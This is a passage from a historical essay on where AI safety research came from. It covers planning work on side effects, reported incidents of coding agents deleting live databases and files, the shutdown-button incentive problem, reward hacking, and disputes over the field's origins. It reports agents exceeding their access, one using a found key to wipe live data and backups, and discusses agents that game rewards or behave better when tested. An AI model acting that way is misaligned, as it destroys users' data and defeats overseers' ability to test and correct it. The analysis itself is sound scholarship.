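Klassen and colleagues called incomplete goals "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature" but did not discuss Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on the subject. They said they were inspired by Krakovna, Turner and others who worked on learning. Krakovna and colleagues cited McCarthy and Hayes on the frame problem but not the 1994 paper, even though one of their examples was an agent that deletes files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus. Turner and colleagues did not mention the 1994 paper in their review of earlier work. When Zhang and colleagues summarised the literature on side effects in 2020, the earliest work they named was *Concrete Problems*.

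Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper was not hard to find. The volume *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* reprinted it in 2009, and *Concrete Problems* cites it near the end. Even so, planning researchers seem to have rediscovered one of their own field's problems through machine learning.

This time the problem attracted a community of researchers. Klassen and colleagues built on several groups' work and later published a study of "epistemic" side effects, which concern what others know or believe. *Expectation Alignment* (2024), on rewards that fail to match what people expect, cites both that study and the 2018 work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise urged other planning researchers to work on the problem. They expected planning systems to use models learned from data, which might describe the world in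 enough detail to reveal side effects that users had not thought of.

### Agents that really deleted the files

Language-model agents now write code and run commands on their users' computers, much as the 1994 softbot was supposed to. Some have destroyed the data they were working with. The software investor Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025 that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

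In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS when it found an access key in the code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy, and that backups restored only part of the data.

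The coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. That is about 466 files a second, too fast for anyone to object. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to mishandled junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that follows such a link while deleting one folder can empty the other. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

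In its report *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells data-security products, counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Nobody can turn this count into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents complete, and many accounts of individual cases depend on what the affected users reported.

The results look like Weld and Etzioni's example, but the causes mostly differ. The softbot had fully accurate information about its situation and deleted the files because nothing in its goal required it to keep them. The agent that confused two databases had a false belief about where it was. The agent in the linked-folders case apparently did not expect the effect of its command. A 1994 planner with the same false beliefs would have tested these actions, found no violation and carried them out. The PocketOS case may be closer to the softbot, if the agent knew it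 was deleting live data.

Most of the 1994 assumptions fail for these agents. The agents don't have complete and correct information about the computer, and other people and programs change it while they work. A command may run a script whose effects nobody has listed. Instructions and prohibitions usually reach the model as ordinary text, which influences what it does but doesn't guarantee that it will comply, whereas the 1994 planner could not add a forbidden action to its plan. Weld and Etzioni's observation that most computer actions are reversible holds up better. Programmers keep old versions of their code, so they can usually undo an agent's edits, but they can recover a deleted database only if it had a backup that the agent could not reach.

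Current safeguards therefore focus on limiting what an agent can reach. Developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts access to the rest of the computer, and give them credentials that work only on test data. They also keep backups where the agent cannot reach them and require it to ask before running risky commands. Requests for permission fail if people approve everything or turn the requests off. The other measures are more like the fence around an industrial robot, because they work even if no one predicts what the agent will do.

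### What the earlier researchers missed

Wiener worried about objectives that people had written badly. Designers now often have a model learn the objective from examples or people's ratings instead. Turing's schoolmaster gave his signals to the machine directly. Turing did not imagine a second program that learned to predict those signals, or a machine that exploited that program's mistakes. Turner and colleagues mention one such case, in which an agent playing the video game Pong exploited a learned reward by hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely.

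The engineers who tested safety-critical systems in the 1990s worried about systems that changed after a test, but not about systems that might recognise a test and behave better during it. If a system did that, even thousands of hours of testing without a failure would be little evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Amodei and colleagues raised this possibility when they suggested deliberately planting weaknesses as "trip wires" to catch an agent that was hacking its reward. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trip wires and do harm less obviously. Wiener had come fairly close to this idea when he compared machines to an intelligent slave, but he drew no conclusion about testing.

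Michie's 1972 group came closest to foreseeing systems that nobody understands, but expected the difficulty to come from the size and number of human-written systems. A neural network's workings come from training, so there may be no author's intention to find in any part of it. The Sharkeys had already faced this problem in 1997.

### Influence, rediscovery or resemblance

These correspondences differ in how much evidence there is that the later researchers used the earlier work.

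| Earlier idea | Later counterpart | Relation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring only where the robot can return (2012) | Safe exploration and relative reachability | Influence | Amodei and colleagues cite it, and Krakovna and colleagues set out to correct its weaknesses |
| Constraints on a softbot (1994) | Penalties for side effects | Probably rediscovery | The question is the same, but the method came from safe exploration |
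| Constraints on a softbot (1994) | Plans with few side effects | Rediscovery | Klassen and colleagues credit research on learning |
| Wiener's badly chosen purpose | Wrongly specified objectives | Rediscovery, or influence at second hand | Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but not Wiener |
| McCarthy's reward button | Coercing the person who gives the reward | Rediscovery | The argument is the same, but they cite McCarthy only on the frame problem |
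| Electric Elves agents that postponed meetings | Safe actions while waiting for oversight | Rediscovery | The difficulty is the same, with no citation |
| The frame problem | Side effects | Loose resemblance | Later researchers cite it but do not use its solutions |
| Programs that understand programs | Research on how neural networks work | Loose resemblance | The aim is similar, but the 1972 group had no method to pass on |
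| Fences and interlocks | Sandboxes and restricted credentials | Loose resemblance | The function is similar, but the methods come from computer security |

The entry for side-effect penalties is the least certain. Amodei and colleagues knew of the 1994 paper, and Krakovna and colleagues had read Amodei, so the idea could have reached Krakovna's group that way without a citation. But Krakovna and colleagues explained in detail which earlier methods they were trying to improve, and those methods came from research on robots that explore.

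## 2015 to 2026: Competing accounts of where the field came from

Recent papers on AI safety often begin with a short history of the field, and the histories conflict. In some, the field grew out of worries about machines more intelligent than people, while in others it continues the work of engineers who made aircraft, power stations and software safer. Few of either kind mention the planning programs and expert systems whose designers dealt with some of the same problems decades earlier.

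### From Turing to Bostrom

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) divides the history of what it calls AI existential safety, or preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction, into three periods. It describes most thought about alignment or human-level AI before 2000 as "extremely speculative". Its examples include Turing's conjectures, Good's intelligence explosion and a 1993 essay in which the novelist Vernor Vinge considered the physical extinction of humanity. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to reason more formally about machines as agents that maximise expected value. The third period began soon after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), when money and researchers arrived and advances in neural networks encouraged more experiments.

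The formal approach did raise new problems. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and others about a machine with a shutdown button. Suppose the machine expects 10 points for finishing its task. If its designers assign 5 points to shutdown, the machine does better by stopping anyone from pressing the button. If they assign 15, it does better by making people press it. If they adjust the value so that the machine is indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The engineers who put emergency stops on factory robots never faced this difficulty, because their robots did not choose actions by predicting who would press the button.

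Other ideas from the period were less new. Bostrom's imaginary machine, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because making paperclips is its only goal, is close to Wiener's example of the bottle factory. Burden and colleagues leave Wiener, planners and expert systems out of their account of the years before 2000. This is partly because their subject is threats to humanity, and a softbot that deletes files is not one. But they define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a single person. Weld and Etzioni's planner, which refused to delete a user's only copy of a file, was an attempt at alignment in this sense. They published it in 1994 with formal definitions and an algorithm, which counts against the view that the field was still speculating then.

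Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *Large Language Model Safety*, a survey of current research. They date concern about intelligent machines to a book Wiener published in 1950, and call the early concerns "largely speculative and theoretical" because no highly capable AI existed. That description fits Good's work, but the Electric Elves agents had cancelled real meetings by 2000.

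Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* can make even Wiener look more speculative than he was. It takes his 1960 article to suggest that capable machines may question human control and then dominate people. Wiener did write about domination, but his warning about machines that obey instructions literally does not depend on it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) give a shorter history in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They write that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", and that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, turned these philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. They connect negative side effects with Bostrom's paperclips, and scalable oversight with the problem of supervising a superintelligence. *Concrete Problems* cites both men, but it draws far more on robotics and control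 engineering.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits Bostrom's works of 2011 and 2014 with first describing alignment as a preventive agenda, separate from the effort to make AI more capable. This is hard to accept for prevention in general, because Weld and Etzioni had already devoted a paper to preventing harm, and Yudkowsky had written a book-length treatment of Friendly AI in 2001.

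### From safety engineering

The competing account credits engineers with the field's origins. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote in 2025 that the field has "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices", and that attention to existential risk may have overshadowed decades of technical progress on reliable AI. Their brief history runs from aircraft and medicines to internet safety, but omits the work on planners and expert systems that would have provided examples of that progress.

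Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues for system safety in particular. The policy brief responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, and appeared just before an international summit in Paris. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, argues that Leveson and other system safety engineers had studied the hazards of software for decades, while the experts concentrated on technical fixes to AI models. Like Leveson, Dobbe separates reliability from safety, which also depends on operators, managers and the organisation around them. The experts recommended system safety approaches in the body of their report but not in the executive summary.

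Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object to the assumption that AI is so unlike earlier technology that safety "must be reinvented from scratch". They attribute this assumption to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among others. They draw their own lessons from disasters such as the space shuttle Challenger explosion, the Therac-25 overdoses and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In several of these cases, people inside the organisation knew about the danger, but managers ignored it or did not pass the information on.

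Dobbe and Kroll's group give good reasons for AI researchers to study system safety, but their complaints are evidence against the idea that AI safety grew out of that discipline. If AI safety researchers had learned their methods from Leveson, nobody would need to urge them to read her work.

Challenger and the Therac-25 are also weaker evidence of ancestry than some cases from the expert-systems period, because neither involved AI. In the work on Fox's medical safety rules and the Austrian railway safety bag, and in the discussion on the York mailing list, people applied the methods of safety engineering to AI before 2001.

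Some engineers do cite work from that period. *Safe AI*, a 2022 report by Harald Rueß and Simon Burton in Munich, describes the challenge as "not exactly new" and refers to Michael Rodd's article from the 1990s, so the nearly identical titles are not a coincidence. Rueß and Burton also cite *Concrete Problems* and John Rushby's 1988 report for NASA on measuring quality and providing assurance in AI software. These citations document a connection between the early research and present work, at least for this group of engineers.

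A mixed ancestry is more plausible than either single origin. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces both AI safety and AI ethics to the ethics of technology, social studies of science and safety engineering. It adds that alignment research has roots in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's ideas about existential risk, and that both fields took a more formal shape from the mid-2010s. This account doesn't require a single founder, but it doesn't establish what each older field contributed.

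### What 383 papers can show about ancestry

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's literature review is the largest body of evidence offered for the engineering account. On 1 November 2023 they completed a search of the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term such as "AI" or "machine learning" with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They narrowed the results to 2,666 papers with terms for stages in a system's life, such as design or operation. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, which here meant following citations outwards from 11 influential papers.

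They then read the titles and abstracts, followed by the full texts, and excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a clear motive, or applied only to one domain. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

The review sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the data a program learns from. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own rewards, and contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. This distribution supports the review's main claim that peer-reviewed research on AI safety covers much more than human extinction.

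The proportions depend partly on how the search was done. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so it brings in many papers about classifiers that cope with bad data. The search also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many people worried about existential risk publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this and other limits, and describe their findings as a snapshot.

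The review is a much weaker test of ancestry. Its search terms omitted "expert system", "knowledge-based", "planning" and "softbot", so Fox's 1990 editorial could have appeared only if its database entry also contained one of the listed terms for AI. The rule against papers on a single domain would probably have excluded papers on the railway safety bag and many of the medical programs anyway. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's chart of publications by type of risk begins in 2015.

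Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's argument for descent from safety engineering also rests on similarity. For example, they compare tests on simulated agents with flight simulators, but a reinforcement-learning researcher may use a simulator because it is cheap, without having flight simulators in mind. Counting how many of the same 383 papers cite safety engineers could provide better evidence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded how often others had cited each paper, which measures its influence on later work rather than how much it drew on earlier work.

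### Has the meaning of "safety" crept?

Which earlier work is treated as the field's origin also affects what looks like a recent addition to it. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. Bullying is one of his examples. In the 1970s researchers applied the word to children who repeatedly and deliberately hurt someone weaker. It later came to cover adults at work and messages online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because these are new kinds of case. It also came to cover single or unintended acts, which he calls vertical creep because these are milder cases.

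Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened both horizontally and vertically as people have applied it to AI. They start from a common definition in safety science, the academic study of accidents and how to prevent them. Under this definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that horizontal creep has added existential risk and systemic injustice, such as a hiring program that discriminates. Vertical creep has added harm to emotional wellbeing, such as anxiety or dependence on a chatbot, whereas safety engineers had mainly considered death, injury and severe psychological damage.

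Fearnley and Habli think changes in the technology explain much of this, and they do not say whether the overall effect is good or bad. A wider concept encourages people to look for more kinds of harm. It may also improve safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use), because developers have to state which harms they mean. The downside is vagueness and quarrels within the field. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

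Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for starting with safety science. Many authors regard AI safety as an extension of it, international standards such as IEC 61508 use its definition, and the definition is clear. Clarity and legal standing are good reasons to use the definition as a standard for comparison. But concept creep means that one concept grew over time, so the claim that it occurred depends on whether AI safety descended from safety science. Fearnley and Habli support this link by citing a review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, which compared topics and did not trace descent. In a footnote, Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular.

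A history that starts from the phrase "AI safety" puts events in a different order. Hibbard in 2003 and Yampolskiy in 2011 used the phrase mainly for very powerful future machines, so existential risk appears early and everyday harms later. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes the same order. In its account, concern in the mid-2000s centred on hypothetical machines with general intelligence, and some researchers widened the term as ordinary AI systems spread. Both histories can be accurate if two groups with different ideas of safety came to share a name. Whether existential risk or discrimination looks like the later addition depends on whether one starts with fences around robots or with Friendly AI.

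Early AI research does not fit the narrow definition very well either. In 2001 Pynadath and Tambe wrote safety constraints to stop software agents from cancelling meetings, a milder harm than any on safety science's list. In 1989 the Boden working party warned about systems with built-in values that the people affected did not share. A broad idea of safety therefore existed before chatbots and recommendation algorithms, although new technology may well have made it more common.

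### Experts, harms and money

Fearnley and Habli observe that the boundaries of a field affect which risks come first, whose expertise counts and which work gets funded. This is also true of the boundaries they propose. They work at the University of York, in a programme on the safety of autonomous systems that the university runs with the Lloyd's Register Foundation. If safety science is the starting point, people who know how to analyse hazards and write safety cases are the experts, and anyone who wants to add another kind of harm has to justify it. Dobbe similarly concludes that Europe should build up a system safety discipline. Such interests are a reason to check the history separately from the recommendation, though they do not make an argument wrong.

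A history centred on Good and Bostrom favours people who have thought about superintelligence and tried to forecast its arrival. It also treats preventing future catastrophe as the field's original purpose, so money spent on reducing present-day discrimination can look like a diversion. Critics make the opposite complaint, that speculation about extinction takes funds and attention from people whom AI is already harming.

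*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines the group that benefits most from this history. It describes the group as an epistemic community, meaning people with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and traces its growth to the early 2000s. Many of the community's ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The paper draws on the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. It begins with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, chooses a career in reducing risks from AI and ends up at a technology company.

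Funding helped spread these ideas. In 2022 the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund collapsed with his company within a year, but the community kept its influence, and policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to it for advice. Kroll and colleagues quote Ahmed's group as finding that the community had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and did not engage with outside work.

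Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side. The division was not clean, however, because about half of those authors had published work that matched both sets of keywords. Five per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two sides.

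Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who worked on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Most thought studies with human participants were valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less and collaborate less with other disciplines. Bo's group recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the division may be sharper elsewhere.

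Navaie's proposed norms for the field combine the two histories, taking the problem from Bostrom and the standards of proof from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where regulators demand stronger evidence when a failure would do more damage. Navaie uses the aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no comparable accident statistics and no settled list of failures. Chris Harper questioned in 2000 whether that limit made sense for intelligent systems. Navaie also cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work on the limits of what testing can prove, so part of the older safety literature has reached alignment research directly.

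In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the share of all alignment papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie credits a philosopher with the purpose of this research, but auditors and safety engineers would gain authority over it if the field made independent checks the norm.

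### Who built the institutions

People who favour the existential-risk history can answer that their own community made AI safety a career, whatever engineers did earlier. Its members founded the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the organisations that later promoted the name "AI safety". The earlier history has nothing comparable, since even the researchers who worked on safe expert systems never had regular funding or a way to recruit students.

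Ahmed and colleagues criticize this community, but their findings support the reply. Career advice brings in and trains newcomers, forums give them somewhere to publish, and donors and prizes provide money. These are most of the things that distinguish a discipline from a group of people with a shared interest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

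Formal academic venues are the weakest part of the case. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the complete proceedings of two conferences that both began in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers.

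The reply also does not explain where the methods came from. Existential-risk organisations may have created the jobs while control engineers and machine-learning researchers supplied much of the technique. The penalties for side effects, for example, developed out of research on robots that explore without getting stuck.

### Two institutes change their names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies kept working on the risks of advanced models. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers that July, they still counted the British institute among the organisations doing AI safety research.

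The British name change did affect which harms the institute emphasised. Fearnley and Habli report that its earlier description of safety included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. When the government announced the new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

"Security" describes only part of what such an institute might study. Lin and colleagues use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. Stealing a model or tricking it into ignoring its rules is a security problem. A model that pursues a goal nobody intended is a safety problem, even if a security institute studies it.

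A historian who relied on official names might therefore wrongly conclude that two governments gave up on AI safety in 2025. Searching documents from the 1990s for "AI safety" could mislead in the same way, because the people doing that work then called it something else.

### What evidence could decide

The two histories lead to different expectations about what the field's early members read, where they trained and which words they used.

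| Evidence | If the field grew out of safety engineering | If it grew out of the existential-risk community | What has turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Early papers would cite Leveson, safety standards or hazard analysis | They would cite Good, Yudkowsky or Bostrom | Yampolskiy's 2011 proposal cited neither Leveson nor the standards. Amodei and colleagues cited Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but relied more on robotics and control engineering |
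| Careers | Early members would have worked on aircraft, railways or medical systems | They would have come through forums, reading groups and career advice | Ahmed and colleagues describe the route through forums and career advice |
| Word use | Engineers would have used "AI safety" before futurists did | Futurists would have used it first | Hibbard used "AI safety" on a futurist mailing list in 2003, but Rodd had written about "safe AI" in the 1990s |

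This evidence favours the existential-risk history as an account of where the field's organisations and name came from, but it doesn't favour either history on the origin of the methods.

Citations are the easiest of these to check, but they can mislead, since authors sometimes cite famous works they have not read. Roytburg and Miller used shared authorship partly because citations are a noisy sign of influence. Their method works for people active at the same time, but it would not detect the influence of someone who retired in 1995. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when groups share venues without engaging much with each other, one may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. This had already happened with the concept of side effects, even within planning research.

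Careers could reveal influence that citations miss. Weld, Etzioni and some of the people who had responded to them came into contact with the newer community through the 2009 panel and the 2015 open letter. It would be more informative to know whether their students, or Fox's, later took jobs in AI safety.

Archives may change our understanding of the field's origins most, as they did when Powell reconstructed the Serbelloni meeting. Applications to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme could reveal whether researchers started new projects or relabelled existing ones, which would also test Krueger's explanation of why people adopted the name. Mailing lists are useful too, because every message has a date and an author. In 2000, the safety engineers at York were discussing programs that change themselves, while futurists on another list were discussing Friendly AI. Anyone who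 wrote to both lists could have carried ideas between the two groups, and comparing the senders' names would be an easy way to look for such a person.
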